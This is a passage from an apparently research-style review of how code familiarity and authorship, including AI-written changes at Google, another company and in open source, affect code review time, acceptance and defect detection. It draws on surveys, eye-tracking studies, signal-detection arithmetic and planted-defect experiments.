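All of these studies compare a change with a project or a general standard. Structural familiarity also depends on the reviewer, but the records contain much less about that. In the survey by Gousios and colleagues, 42% of maintainers said they hand a review to somebody else if they don't know the code. Similarly, nearly all programmers in the earlier survey at Microsoft said unfamiliar files take longer to review.

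When maintainers hand reviews to others, the effect of experience is also harder to detect in the records. If they hand off the difficult changes to files they don't know and keep the easy ones, the reviews done by people unfamiliar with the files will be unusually quick. In a simple comparison, familiarity could then appear to make no difference to review time, or even to increase it.

The large datasets don't directly measure a reviewer's experience with the files a pull request changes. Zhang and colleagues include the number of previous reviews in the project and the number of commits to those files, but not how often the reviewer had worked on them. Zou and colleagues considered comparing each pull request with the maintainer's style instead of with the existing file. They decided against it because they saw no reliable way to identify that style, even from the pull requests a maintainer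 had merged.

### Newcomers, weaker code and what correlations can show

Newcomers to a project may write code that matches its style less well and also contains more mistakes. Hellendoorn and colleagues found that contributors with more experience conformed more closely to the project's style. If maintainers reject newcomers' code because of its mistakes, style will look like a cause of rejection even if it doesn't affect their decisions.

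A made-up example shows how large this illusion can be. Suppose regular contributors submit 500 pull requests and newcomers submit another 500, and 80% of the regulars' pull requests conform to the project's style, compared with 40% of the newcomers'. Maintainers ignore style and accept 90% of the regulars' pull requests and 60% of the newcomers'.

| | Conforming | Accepted | Not conforming | Accepted |
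|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulars | 400 | 360 | 100 | 90 |
| Newcomers | 200 | 120 | 300 | 180 |
| Total | 600 | 480 (80%) | 400 | 270 (67.5%) |

In this example, conforming pull requests are accepted 12.5 percentage points more often, even though style did not affect any decision. Comparing regular contributors only with each other, and newcomers only with each other, removes the gap. In real data, this method is only as good as the measure of experience. A count of merged pull requests, for instance, doesn't distinguish careful newcomers from careless ones.

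Contributor experience may confound the results on formatting less than it seems to. When Zou and colleagues dropped style from their model of merging, the coefficient for previously merged pull requests rose only from 0.874 to 0.883. That means experienced contributors were only slightly more consistent on the 37 style criteria, which a style checker can enforce for anyone. Pull request size is the bigger confounder in that study, while experience is probably the bigger one for Hellendoorn and colleagues, whose measure covers habits that take longer to learn.

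*Broken Windows* (2024) examined a large body of C and Java code and found that inconsistent style was not necessarily related to the code's structural quality. This weakens the argument that style is only a proxy for bad code.

The correlations suggest that small departures from a project's formatting seldom determine whether maintainers merge a human-written pull request. They can't show that rewriting the same change in the project's style would save its reviewer any time, because most of the time before a pull request closes is spent waiting. None of these studies counted the defects that reviewers missed.

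Researchers could learn more from records by looking for style changes unrelated to skill. When a project adopts an automatic formatter, its contributors' formatting suddenly conforms while their skill stays the same. If active review time then falls more than in similar projects without a formatter, formatting is a likely cause. Researchers can't study architecture or decomposition this way because no similar tool makes them suddenly conform.

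The reviewer's history with the files could help separate two explanations for why unconventional changes take longer to review. If the cause is unfamiliarity, the delay should be greatest for reviewers who know the files well, since only they have expectations about how the code should look. If the cause is bad writing, reviewers new to the files should be slowed down at least as much as those who know them.

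## How AI-written changes differ from local code and what they cost to review

AI assistants are trained on code from all over the world, so their changes may depart from a project's conventions more often than its regular developers' changes do. If unfamiliar structure takes more work to review, this should show up in review records. At the companies studied, AI-written changes draw more comments and take longer to merge than human-written ones. But they are also larger, which would add review work even if their structure were familiar.

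### Departures from usual practice at Google

Tran and colleagues analysed code that Google's developers submitted between April 2025 and April 2026. Google's tools log whether a person typed each changed byte or an AI tool generated it, so the researchers did not have to guess authorship. The full dataset has 3.52 million changes in all programming languages, but the comparison of code quality covers only C++, with about 350,000 changes and 10.5 million lines. During the year, the AI-generated share of code in Google's major languages rose from 29% to 69%.

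The researchers mostly relied on static analysis, which looks for problems in code without running it. They calculated how often each kind of problem occurred in a given amount of code, then divided the rate for AI-generated code by the rate for human-written code.

| What the researchers counted | AI rate divided by human rate |
|---|---|
| Loops | about 2.0 |
| Uses of the standard library | about 0.4 |
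| Outdated interfaces | 1.41 |
| Unnecessary copying and memory use | 1.39 |
| Interface and coupling problems | 1.15 |
| Overly complex control flow and structure | 0.92 |
| Unclear or inexplicit code | 0.86 |
| Naming and documentation problems | 0.80 |

(In their text, Tran and colleagues put the shortfall in library use at 30–40%, which would be a ratio of 0.6 to 0.7.)

The first two rows probably belong together, because a loop can often replace a call to the standard library, the collection of ready-made functions that comes with C++. Suppose the online shop were written in C++ and had to find out whether a customer has any paid orders:

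```cpp
// With a loop
bool has_paid = false;
for (const auto& order : orders) {
  if (order.status == "paid") {
    has_paid = true;
    break;
  }
}

// With the standard library
bool has_paid = std::any_of(orders.begin(), orders.end(),
    [](const auto& order) { return order.status == "paid"; });
```

A reviewer who knows `any_of` can see from the name what the second version does and only has to check the condition. In the first version, the reviewer also has to check the starting value and the assignment. Still, this loop is a plan that nearly every programmer knows, so the code is familiar. A hand-written loop departs more from local code when it is used in place of a function from the company's own libraries, because colleagues would expect to see that function. Tran and colleagues suspect that this happens because general-purpose models have too little information about a company's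 internal code.

Two checks produce 99% of the warnings in the "interface and coupling problems" category. One concerns which header files (files of shared declarations) a source file includes, and the other concerns definitions placed in header files where they could cause conflicts. Neither check would detect a database query in the wrong layer, so the ratio of 1.15 is very weak evidence about whether AI tools follow a project's architecture.

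The low rate of naming problems is also weak evidence of familiar naming, because a static checker would usually accept a name like `void_purchase`. Function length and complexity don't show whether the AI tools divided the work into functions as the human developers would have. The median AI-generated function had 11 lines and the median human-written one had 15, with the same complexity score.

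Like Zou and colleagues, Tran and colleagues checked the final version of each change, after any corrections reviewers asked for, so the table may understate how much the first drafts differed from local practice.

### Rewriting 50 functions with feedback

To test whether feedback could correct some of these habits, Tran and colleagues chose 50 C++ functions that had at least one efficiency warning. They deleted the body of each function and asked a coding agent (an AI system that can do a programming task by itself) to write it again. The agent got a basic prompt, one with general feedback, or one with feedback on the specific kinds of inefficiency the study had found. They repeated each condition three times, producing 450 rewritten functions before they excluded any invalid ones.

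The basic prompt led to 1.26 targeted warnings per function, general feedback to 1.22 and specific feedback to 1.12. Across the 50 functions, specific feedback reduced warnings from the basic prompt's 63 to 56, a drop of 11.1%. Tran and colleagues give no margin of error for this drop.

They also scored how efficiently the rewritten functions ran. A function got 1 point if it used fewer resources than the original, 0.5 if it used about the same and 0 if it used more. The average score rose from 0.294 to 0.385, a 31% increase. But it stayed below 0.5, so functions that used more resources than the original still outnumbered those that used fewer.

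Tran and colleagues conclude that the models' habits are highly malleable. This seems to overstate the effect on warnings, though the prompts were simple and the models may have been old. The experiment targeted efficiency, gave no feedback on naming or architecture, and involved no human reviewers. It gives some reason to expect that instruction files, which tell agents how to work in a project, can change an assistant's habits, but it did not test whether such a change saves review time.

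### Google's review results and the size of changes

Compared with human-written changes, AI-generated C++ changes received 1.39 times as many review comments overall and 1.92 times as many blocking comment threads, which the author must resolve before submitting the code. They went through 1.24 times as many review iterations, took 1.19 times as long to merge, and failed to build about 1.3 times as often. But developers reverted (undid) merged AI-generated changes only about 0.9 times as often.

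Tran and colleagues present these review results as unadjusted, although the study's methods describe comparisons between changes of similar size. Larger changes draw more comments whoever writes them, and the median AI-generated change had 89 lines and touched three files, compared with 33 lines and two files for the median human-written change.

We can estimate how strong the effect of size would have to be to explain the results by itself. Suppose that an outcome such as the number of comments grows in proportion to the size of a change raised to some power $b$. If AI-generated changes are 89/33 times as large and have $r$ times as many comments, size explains the whole difference when

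$$\left(\frac{89}{33}\right)^b = r, \qquad b = \frac{\ln r}{\ln(89/33)}.$$

For comments, $r = 1.39$ gives $b \approx 0.33$. Doubling the size of a change would then multiply its comments by $2^{0.33} \approx 1.26$.

| Outcome | AI compared with human | Increase per doubling of size that would explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Blocking threads | 1.92 times | 58% |
| Comments | 1.39 times | 26% |
| Review iterations | 1.24 times | 16% |
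| Time to merge | 1.19 times | 13% |

None of these increases is implausible. If comments grew in proportion to size, each doubling would add 100%, and AI-generated changes would have far fewer comments per line than human-written ones. This calculation is rough because it treats every change as median-sized, but it shows that size could account for all of the extra review work, even the blocking threads. The published figures don't rule this out.

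The lower revert rate is also hard to interpret. In the median AI-generated change, 83% of the lines were new code, compared with 60% in the median human-written change. New code may be less likely to break something that already works, so developers might have less reason to revert it. More thorough review could also lower the revert rate.

Some inefficient code still got through review. Over the year, compute use grew about 5% more, and memory use about 8% more, for functions written mostly by AI than for functions written mostly by humans. Tran and colleagues found no clear sign that more review effort, measured in Google's records by review length and number of iterations, helped reviewers catch this kind of problem.

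### What a size-matched comparison would need

A fairer comparison would match AI-written and human-written changes on the number of lines and files and the share of new code. It would also match them on month, because AI use was rising quickly and review practices may have been changing too. The author and the kind of task also matter. Developers may give an assistant routine work and keep difficult changes for themselves, or do the opposite.

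Comparing changes of equal size can hide some of the review work that AI adds, though. If an assistant writes 89 lines for a task that a person would solve in 50, the reviewer has 39 more lines to read, which this comparison leaves out. Researchers therefore need to compare changes that solve the same task to find out how using AI affects total review work, and changes of the same size to find out whether AI-written code is harder to review line for line.

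Even if reviews of closely matched AI and human changes differed, the difference could come from bugs, missing explanations or reviewers' suspicion of AI rather than from unfamiliar structure. To separate these causes, researchers would need to score how well the first submitted version of each change fits the project's conventions, then check whether the difference shrinks when they control for this score. They would also need each reviewer's history with the files, because unfamiliar structure should most delay the reviewers who know the files best.

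### A company that ordered its developers to double their output

He and colleagues came closer to a size-matched comparison. In June 2025, the chief technology officer of the software company they studied told its developers to use AI to double merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The researchers analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. By April 2026, pull requests per active developer had risen to 2.09 times their early-2025 level.

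For review outcomes, they used this model:

$$\log(y_p) = \alpha_{i(p)} + \delta_{t(p)} + \beta\,\mathrm{AI}_p + \zeta_1 \log(1+\mathrm{Size}_p) + \zeta_2 \log(1+\mathrm{Files}_p) + \varepsilon_p$$

$y_p$ is an outcome for pull request $p$, such as its review time. The $\alpha$ and $\delta$ terms control for stable differences between authors and between months, and the $\zeta$ terms control for the number of changed lines and files. $\mathrm{AI}_p$ is 1 if the company labelled the pull request as created by AI, and $\varepsilon_p$ is the part of the outcome the model doesn't explain. The coefficient $\beta$ therefore measures the difference in outcome between AI-written changes and other changes of similar size by the same developer in the same month.

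After the order to double output, AI-written pull requests received about 9% more human comments than comparable ones. They took about 20% longer from the first human review to merging or closing. The number of review rounds and the chance of getting a human review were practically the same.

The 9% is much smaller than Google's unadjusted 39%. This fits the idea that size explains much of Google's result, though the companies differ in too many ways to attribute the gap to size alone. He and colleagues interpret more comments without more review rounds as a sign that reviewers engaged more with the code, not that authors had to rework it more. If reviewers had often sent code back for breaking conventions, we might expect extra rounds, but an author can fix several such problems in one round, so the lack of extra rounds doesn't rule this out.

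The comparison has other weaknesses. Nobody assigned pull requests to AI at random, and the researchers did not control how the company attached the label. By the end of the study, about 90% of pull requests had it, so the remaining human-written ones may have been unusual. The 20% figure also measures elapsed time, not time spent reading.

Meanwhile, the company moved much of its reviewing to AI. The share of pull requests with at least one human review fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. The share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. The average human effort spent reviewing each change may therefore have fallen even if AI-written changes were harder to review.

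He and colleagues found no sign of a sudden drop in quality. The share of pull requests that were reverts declined slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature in the same repository. The number of pull requests grew so much, however, that reverts could have increased even as their share stayed low. Both measures are also coarse, and neither captures defects that nobody had noticed yet.

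When developers at one company started using AI, they produced 44% more pull requests in repositories created since 2022, but only 12% more in older ones, and the second increase was not statistically significant. One reason may be that older code has more unwritten local conventions for an assistant to break. However, the newer repositories also used more modern technology, which models may handle better.

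### Agents' pull requests in open source

Open-source records cover more projects but often show no human reviewer. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) examined 33,596 pull requests that AI agents had opened in GitHub repositories with at least 100 stars (a measure of popularity). Of these, 61% had no recorded review, 23% had reviews only from AI agents, and 16% had recorded human participation in the review.

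In repositories with pull requests from both agents and people, human reviewers visibly took part in reviewing 30.1% of all the agents' pull requests and 30.8% of all the people's. These similar rates give no sign that people ignored AI-written code in particular. The researchers did not control for size, and they did not count people who read a change carefully without commenting.

On agents' pull requests, 26% of human reviewers' comments were instructions to an AI agent, such as telling it to fix a failed check, compared with 1.6% on people's pull requests. A raw comment count therefore partly measures the work of directing an agent, which can be necessary even when its code is conventional.

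Zhong, Noei and colleagues (2026) report in *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* the frequently cited figure that people exchange 11.8% more rounds when they review AI-generated code. They analysed 278,790 conversations attached to particular lines of code in 300 open-source projects. The figure compares 6,519 conversations that a human reviewer started on agents' code with 116,874 on human-written code.

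Zhong and colleagues count each comment as a "round", including the agent's own replies. Conversations about human-written code averaged 1.76 comments, so an 11.8% increase adds about 0.2 comments per conversation. The average is per conversation, so it doesn't show whether an AI-written pull request starts more conversations. Zhong and colleagues also did not match the AI-written and human-written code on size or difficulty.

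In one example, a reviewer asked an agent to move part of a change into a separate pull request. The agent offered to create one, then said it couldn't, and the exchange ran to 16 turns. Rewriting the code in the project's style would not have shortened the conversation.

Zhong and colleagues also sorted the first comment of each conversation by purpose. Human reviewers asked for clarification in 31% of their comments on human-written code but 17% of those on agents' code, where they more often just told the agent what to change. If unfamiliar structure were the main difficulty, we might expect more requests for clarification about agents' code, but reviewers may also see less point in asking an agent why it did something.

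### Which changes reviewers put off

Reviewers mention missing explanations more than unusual style. In the survey of 239 practitioners by Rahman and colleagues, 78% said they had more pull requests to review now that AI-written ones were common in their projects. Their most common reasons for postponing or skipping an AI-written pull request were a vague or generic description (65%), a very large change that the author had not clearly divided up (51%), and missing tests for changed behaviour (51%); 46% chose unfamiliar code without context or a rationale.

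That last answer is the closest to structural familiarity, but it could mean either that the reviewer doesn't know this part of the project or that the code is written in an unfamiliar way. It also mentions missing context, which a better description could supply without changing the code.

Some of the written answers are more directly about local knowledge. Of the 195 respondents who gave a substantive explanation of how their communication had changed, 38% described having to reconstruct missing intent or context, such as the history of the project's architecture. One wrote, "AI does not have tacit knowledge, a human does", and complained of having to supply that knowledge repeatedly.

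Rahman and colleagues also asked how likely respondents were to accept eight kinds of change without further explanation if all automated tests passed. The largest gap was for refactoring, which reorganises code without changing what it does: 52% were likely to accept a human-written change and 20% an AI-written one. For low-risk cleanup, the figures were 86% and 74%. Refactoring is almost entirely about structure, so the gap might reflect doubts about whether AI-written changes fit how a project should be organised, but it might equally reflect doubts about whether the code's behaviour stayed the same.

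These gaps are probably overestimates, because the question about AI-written code always came second and, unlike the question about human-written code, asked about additional human explanation. Reviewers may also treat an actual change differently from how they answer a survey, and may trust code that merely looks plausible more or less than their answers suggest.

### Why agents' pull requests fail

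Style is seldom the recorded reason for rejecting an agent's pull request. In *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests* (2026), it accounted for 3.7% of rejected security-related changes, while 38.8% were closed without explanation. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026) examined 600 rejected pull requests of all kinds. Reviewers had abandoned 38% of them, another 31% failed for reasons that concerned the pull request as a whole, such as duplicating other work or adding an unwanted feature, and 22% failed because of problems with the code itself. Among the 306 rejected fixes in *Understanding the Rejection of Fixes Generated by Agentic Pull Requests* (2026), the most common specific reason was long inactivity, at 17.3%.

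These figures leave out unconventional code that somebody corrected before merging it. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) cites a study by Watanabe and colleagues, which found that projects merged most pull requests by Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, but merged nearly half of them only after people had revised the code. People may have made some of those revisions to fit the code into the project.

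### Whether maintainers would merge code that passes the tests

In a more controlled study, METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, gave maintainers AI-written solutions to tasks that people had already solved. The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark in which models try to fix real problems from open-source projects and automated tests check their solutions. Four maintainers of three of these projects (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest) reviewed 296 AI-written pull requests and said whether they would merge them. METR did not tell the maintainers which pull requests came from AI.

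The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written solutions that the projects had merged years before. They accepted only 68%, which METR used as its baseline. A model with 34% of its solutions accepted would therefore get an adjusted score of 50%. After this adjustment, METR estimates that maintainers would reject roughly half of the AI solutions that pass the automated tests.

The maintainers chose one main reason for each refusal: the code did not solve the problem, it broke something else, or its quality was too low. Low quality included code that was too wordy or did not follow the project's standards. METR did not count violations of project standards separately, so we can't tell from the study how often they were the reason for refusal. Some of the code passed the tests but did not solve the problem, so these violations can't explain all of the refusals.

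METR's comparison partly solves the problem of matching, because the AI and human solutions addressed the same tasks. The tasks were also small, and the human solutions changed about 17 lines on average. But the human solutions had already been through review, which had probably removed many of their departures from convention, whereas the models had only one attempt and couldn't respond to comments. The maintainers also worked without their usual automated style checks, so they may have rejected some code for small problems that the checks would have flagged to its author.

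The AI solutions came from five models, the newest being Claude Sonnet 4.5 from September 2025, so the refusal rate could be quite different for current models. The reasons for refusal also varied among the five. Claude Opus 4 passed the automated tests more often than its predecessor, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but many of the additional passing solutions still had inadequate code quality. Sonnet 4.5 then improved mainly on quality. GPT-5, an OpenAI model from the same period, was considerably weaker on quality than Anthropic's models. How well a model's code meets maintainers' standards therefore seems to depend partly on how its developer trained it, as well as on whether it can solve the problem.

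## Whether familiar code makes errors easier or harder to find

A reviewer may approve a change quickly because the code is easy to check or because they have stopped checking it. Review records don't show which happened, since they don't include the defects that reviewers missed. Familiar structure could lead to either. When most of a change looks the way the reviewer expects, an odd line may stand out, and the reviewer has more attention left for the logic. But a reviewer who expects a certain line may believe they have seen it when it is wrong or missing.

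### Why errors might stand out

Buggy code tends to look unusual to a language model. For *On the “Naturalness” of Buggy Code* (2016), Ray, Hellendoorn and colleagues collected 7,139 bug fixes from ten open-source Java projects and classed a line as buggy if a fix deleted or changed it. They used a language model to calculate the average surprisal of the tokens in each line. The model had learnt from the project's other files and from patterns in the same file, so the score reflected how well a line fit the code around it.

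Buggy lines averaged 6.21 bits and other lines 5.34. Cohen's $d$, the difference divided by the standard deviation, was 0.26, which is small. Large fixes often change lines unrelated to the bug, which shrinks the measured difference. For fixes that removed or changed only one line in a file, about 15% of the total, the difference was about 2 bits and $d$ was 0.61.

By these figures, surprise is a real cue to bugs but a weak one by itself. In signal detection theory, $d'$ measures how well someone tells faulty passages from sound ones. If surprisal is normally distributed with equal variance for buggy and correct lines, a reviewer who flags lines only because they look surprising has a $d'$ equal to Cohen's $d$. If that reviewer wrongly flagged 5% of the correct lines, they would catch about 8% of all buggy lines, or 15% of the one-line bugs.

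A familiar style might make buggy lines easier to distinguish from correct ones. The published figures imply that line scores have a standard deviation of about 3.3 bits, so a buggy line that scores 2 bits above the rest is hard to distinguish from correct lines that are unusual for harmless reasons. If writing a whole change in the project's style reduced the standard deviation to 2 bits without changing the 2-bit gap, the reviewer's $d'$ would rise from about 0.6 to 1.0. Nobody has measured whether this happens, but we would expect it if regular code makes errors stand out.

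Ray and colleagues describe a bug that closely resembles the online shop's missing ownership check. In Lucene, a search library, a developer created a directory without checking whether the operation had succeeded, though the project's code usually includes that check. The line scored 9.21 bits before the fix and 5.34 after it.

The opposite happened in Netty, a networking library. A developer copied an error message from elsewhere and forgot to change `maxChunkSize` to `maxHeaderSize`. Because the buggy line matched existing code, it scored as more familiar (2.70 bits) than the corrected line (8.45 bits).

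Bugs that survived longer were also less surprising. Those that developers fixed within nine months had clearly higher surprisal than the rest, with a $d$ of 0.62 or more. Ray and colleagues suggest that surprising bugs may be easier to find and fix, or that they may cause failures that users encounter sooner. The first explanation would mean people notice unusual code, but the data can't separate it from the second.

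Ray and colleagues also tested surprisal as a way to choose which lines to inspect. Their best version adjusted the score for the type of line and how often lines of that type had been buggy. For the same inspection effort, it found about as many bugs as two common static checkers. Without these adjustments, inspecting the most surprising 5% of lines was no better than inspecting random lines in several projects, partly because some types of line, such as method declarations, are surprising even when they are correct.

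In these tests, the model got credit for marking buggy lines, on the assumption that a person who looks at a marked line will recognise the bug. Ray and colleagues acknowledge that their results don't show that the method helps developers, and they propose a controlled experiment to find out.

### Why errors might go unnoticed

Readers can also think they saw code that they only expected to see. The experts in Détienne's recall experiment remembered typical details that were not in the program, and a reviewer could similarly believe they had seen an ownership check that was missing.

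Spinellis (2026) argues in *Why reviewing AI-generated code is devilishly hard* that AI assistants make this problem worse. A language model builds code from probable next tokens, so even its faulty code tends to look plausible. People make mistakes for many reasons, such as overload or overconfidence, and a reviewer who thinks differently from the author can often spot them.

Spinellis also points out that programmers working without AI must understand unfamiliar code before they can change it successfully. But reviewers can approve a change that passes the automated tests while wrongly believing that they understand it, and code that is easy to read may encourage this belief. Spinellis supports the argument with general psychology, including research on automation bias (people's tendency to trust automated systems too much), which found that people accept incorrect suggestions and overlook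 problems that the system failed to address. However, Spinellis does not report an experiment on code review.

The findings on surprisal came from code written before AI assistants were common, and the argument suggests they may apply less well to AI-written code. If assistants seldom write improbable lines, more of their bugs may resemble Netty's copied variable than Lucene's missing check, and surprisal would be a poorer guide to where the bugs are. But code that is plausible in general, like the shop's `void_purchase` function, can still be unfamiliar to a particular reviewer.

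Two eye-tracking results that Khojah and colleagues cite give some indirect support to the worry that readable code may get less of the attention that helps reviewers find bugs. Park and colleagues found that people looked at code for less time when it followed the readability rule of minimizing nesting, but that logic errors did not change the total review time. Chandrika and colleagues found a correlation between how long people looked at buggy code and how many bugs they found. But this correlation may exist because careful reviewers both look longer and find more bugs, and readable code may need less attention.

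Familiarity may also affect how many errors reviewers find by changing how much they trust the code. *An Eye for Trust* (Yabesi, Amini and colleagues, 2026) summarises earlier experiments in which programmers' trust in code depended partly on its readability and on the reputation of its source. Trusting readable code is reasonable if it contains fewer bugs. To show that this trust makes reviewers miss bugs, an experiment would need to plant the same bugs in readable and unreadable versions of the code and count how many reviewers miss in each.

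### How better judgement can go with more missed defects

Both effects could occur in the same review. Familiarity might make a reviewer better at telling defective changes from sound ones, which would raise $d'$ (sensitivity). It might also make them more reluctant to object, which would raise $c$ (the criterion). Solving the earlier formulas for the hit rate $H$ and the false-alarm rate $FA$ gives

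$$H = \Phi\left(\frac{d'}{2} - c\right), \qquad FA = \Phi\left(-\frac{d'}{2} - c\right).$$

Suppose a reviewer judges 100 defective changes and 100 sound ones, and objects to those that seem defective. These are invented values:

| Code under review | $d'$ | $c$ | Defective changes missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar | 1.0 | 0 | 31 | 31 |
| Familiar, reviewer equally willing to object | 1.5 | 0 | 23 | 23 |
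| Familiar, reviewer less willing to object | 1.5 | 0.5 | 40 | 11 |

If familiarity only improves the reviewer's judgement, they miss 23 defective changes instead of 31. If it also makes them more willing to accept changes, they miss 40, even though they still tell the two kinds of change apart better than they did with unfamiliar code. By the formula for $H$, the reviewer misses more defects whenever $c$ rises by more than half as much as $d'$, which in this example means a rise in $c$ of more than 0.25.

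A reviewer who misses more defects can still do better overall. The more accepting reviewer misses 9 more defective changes in familiar code than in unfamiliar code, but raises 20 fewer false alarms. With equal numbers of defective and sound changes, the result is worse overall if a missed defect is more than about 2.2 times as harmful as a false alarm. With nine sound changes for every defective one, the threshold rises to about 20 times. A missing ownership check could easily be that harmful, but a typo in a log message would not be.

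An experiment on familiarity therefore has to record both missed defects and false alarms. A reviewer who had become more accepting would seem worse at judging code if the experiment counted only missed defects, and better if it counted only false alarms.

### The same six defects in tidy and untidy code

Albayrak and Davenport (2010), in *Impact of Maintainability Defects on Code Inspections*, recorded both. They gave 88 first-year computing students one of four versions of a Java program of about 100 lines. All four contained the same six functional defects, meaning errors in what the program does. One version followed the usual conventions for names and indentation, and the others broke one or both.

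| Version | Students | Functional defects found, out of 6 | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional | 23 | 2.22 | 5.61 |
| Ten naming problems | 22 | 2.32 | 4.73 |
| Ten indentation problems | 19 | 1.79 | 4.74 |
| Six naming and four indentation problems | 24 | 1.63 | 6.96 |

Students found 25% fewer functional defects in the two badly indented versions than in the other two ($p = 0.042$). Naming problems made no significant difference. Albayrak and Davenport also found no significant difference between versions in the number of defects found per unit of time. Students did not find many more defects in any other version than in the conventional one, so nothing suggests that tidy code made them careless.

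Students found fewer defects and raised more false alarms in the version with both kinds of problem than in the conventional one. A change in their willingness to report defects can't explain this by itself, because it would have moved both numbers in the same direction. Untidy code may therefore have made the students worse at telling errors from correct code. The evidence is thin, however, because neither difference is statistically significant ($t$ is about 1.6 for each, calculated from the published averages and standard deviations).

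The paper reports that combining both kinds of problem produced 47% more false alarms, but that is relative to the versions with only one kind. The combined version drew 24% more than the conventional version. Oddly, the conventional version also drew more false alarms than the versions with only one kind. The students' checklist asked them to look for naming and indentation problems as well as functional defects, so those with the conventional version may have reported naming and indentation problems that weren't there.

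The checklist also complicates the main result, because reporting bad indentation takes time that students could have spent on functional defects. However, reporting bad names should have had a similar effect and apparently didn't. The students also sat by course section, so their assignment to versions was not fully random.

This experiment is the closest to a direct test, but its conditions differ from those of reviewing AI-written changes. It tested general Java conventions on students who had never inspected code and did not know the program. Indentation had the clearest effect, and an automatic formatter can fix that before a reviewer sees the code. The students also knew they were looking for defects, whereas reviewers at work usually expect most changes to be fine, so the experiment was unlikely to detect complacency.

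### Who seems to have written the code

Reviewers' willingness to object to the same code can depend on whether they think AI wrote it. In *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026), practitioners described themselves as stricter with AI-written pull requests. The paper reports on 239 respondents, presumably from the same survey as the findings on postponed reviews. About 65% said they initially trusted AI-written code less than human-written code. If part of a change remained uncertain and they had no time to verify it, 44% would block an AI-written change, compared with 19% for a human-written one. They were also more likely to want to reason through the critical cases themselves before approving an AI-written change.

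If reviewers behaved as they described, they would have a lower $c$ for AI-written code, catching more defects and raising more false alarms. But most experiments that change only the label on the code have not found this.

*Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases Code Review* (Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest of these experiments, in which 447 software engineers at Microsoft rated the same four pieces of code. For each piece, the researchers randomly varied the author's stated seniority (junior or very senior) and stated use of AI. The AI label had no detectable effect on ratings of the code or its author. The senior title raised ratings of the code by about 0.15 and of the author's competence by about 0.18 on standardised scales.

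Three of the four pieces of code contained planted bugs, but the researchers measured ratings and the number of comments, not how many bugs reviewers found. Reviewers rated the same code higher when its author had a senior title, but the title did not affect the number of comments. We don't know whether it made reviewers miss more bugs.

Butler and colleagues attribute the lack of an AI effect to how common AI use was among the engineers, 98% of whom used it to write code. They cite a study by Gai and colleagues at a Chinese technology company, where reviewers rated authors who had used AI as 9% less competent. The lower ratings came from reviewers who had not adopted AI themselves. Another possible explanation is that some of the Microsoft engineers did not notice the label, which was part of a short message. The researchers did not check whether each participant had read it.

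In an older experiment, Huang, Leach and colleagues gave 37 students pull requests labelled as written by a man, a woman or a machine (*Biases and Differences in Code Review using Medical Imaging and Eye-Tracking*). According to Rahman and colleagues, the students accepted machine-labelled changes less often, but the effect was small, and the supposed author was an automatic repair tool, not a modern assistant.

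Yabesi and colleagues also studied 37 students, who reviewed six patches to a charting library while an eye tracker recorded where they looked. Describing each patch's author as senior or junior changed how the students distributed their attention but did not significantly change their performance. Students rated patches labeled high-priority as better, but the label did not affect whether they accepted them. Ratings can therefore shift without changing decisions, which makes them a poor substitute for counting missed defects.

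*The effect of complexity and provenance on code review decisions* (2026) comes closer to measuring this. 385 participants accepted or rejected a proposed code revision that was either correct or incorrect, so the researchers could count wrong acceptances and wrong rejections separately. Participants accepted incorrect revisions more often when the code was more complex, while labelling the revision as human-written or AI-written had no statistically supported effect. If unfamiliar structure strains reviewers as complexity does, it might also make them accept more errors. But complexity may have made the errors harder to see, which need not be true of unfamiliar structure.

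The survey and the experiments may disagree because people don't act as they say they do. They may also disagree because the survey asked about AI-written pull requests in general, which can differ from human-written ones in size, explanation and style, whereas the experiments kept the code the same. If reviewers are more careful because of how the code looks, code from an assistant that copies the project's style could get less of that extra scrutiny, though nobody seems to have tested this.

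Interviews by Khojah and colleagues suggest how familiar code might make errors harder to find. Of the 32 practitioners in their eye-tracking experiment, 12 said they looked for different things in code labelled as AI-generated. Those who trusted AI more expected few logic errors, so they concentrated on readability, conventions and consistency with the rest of the code, while those who trusted it less concentrated on the logic. The more trusting reviewers would find little to object to in code that follows every convention, and might approve it without checking the logic closely.

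The label also had less effect on how long participants looked at simple, familiar-looking code. It added about 5 seconds to the time they spent on a six-line passage with nested conditions, but made little difference for passages that took less time to review. Khojah and colleagues contrast the six-line passage with a five-line function that was both simpler and followed the pattern of the code around it, so we can't tell whether simplicity or familiarity reduced the label's effect. The shorter time may also have been enough to find any faults.

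### Defects that break a convention and defects that follow one

Familiarity probably matters differently for different defects. The missing ownership check breaks a convention, and a reviewer who knows that convention has a specific reason to object, even without thinking about what an attacker might do. Now suppose the assistant includes the check but makes a different mistake:

```python
# services/order_service.py
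def cancel(order_id, user):
    order = order_repository.get_or_404(order_id)
    require_owner(order, user)
    require_status(order, "shipped")
    order_repository.set_status(order, "cancelled")
    return order
```

The shop lets customers cancel orders that are paid for but not yet shipped. This function instead accepts only orders that have already shipped. Yet it calls the right helpers in the right order, and `"shipped"` is a normal status in this codebase. To find the error, the reviewer has to know the business rule and compare it with the code. Knowing the project's structure helps only indirectly, by leaving more time for that comparison.

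Lucene's unchecked directory and Netty's copied variable differ in much the same way. A language model trained on the project might flag a defect like Lucene's but would tend to miss one like Netty's.

The prediction is less clear for people. A reviewer who knows the convention knows what should be there, but may mentally fill in a missing line without noticing, or overlook the token in its place that a model would flag.

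A team can often write an automatic check for a convention such as "every function that alters an order must call `require_owner`", so human reviewers matter most for errors in code that follows every convention. An experiment that planted only violations of conventions could find that familiar structure helps reviewers a lot, but this benefit would disappear once a team automated the checks.

### The missing experiment

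A direct test would give reviewers who know a project the same defects in code that follows the project's structure and in code that doesn't. No published experiment appears to have done this. Albayrak and Davenport kept the defects the same, but their reviewers were students who did not know the program. *First Come First Served* was closer to normal work because reviewers did not know that the change contained planted bugs, but it varied the order of the files rather than their structure.

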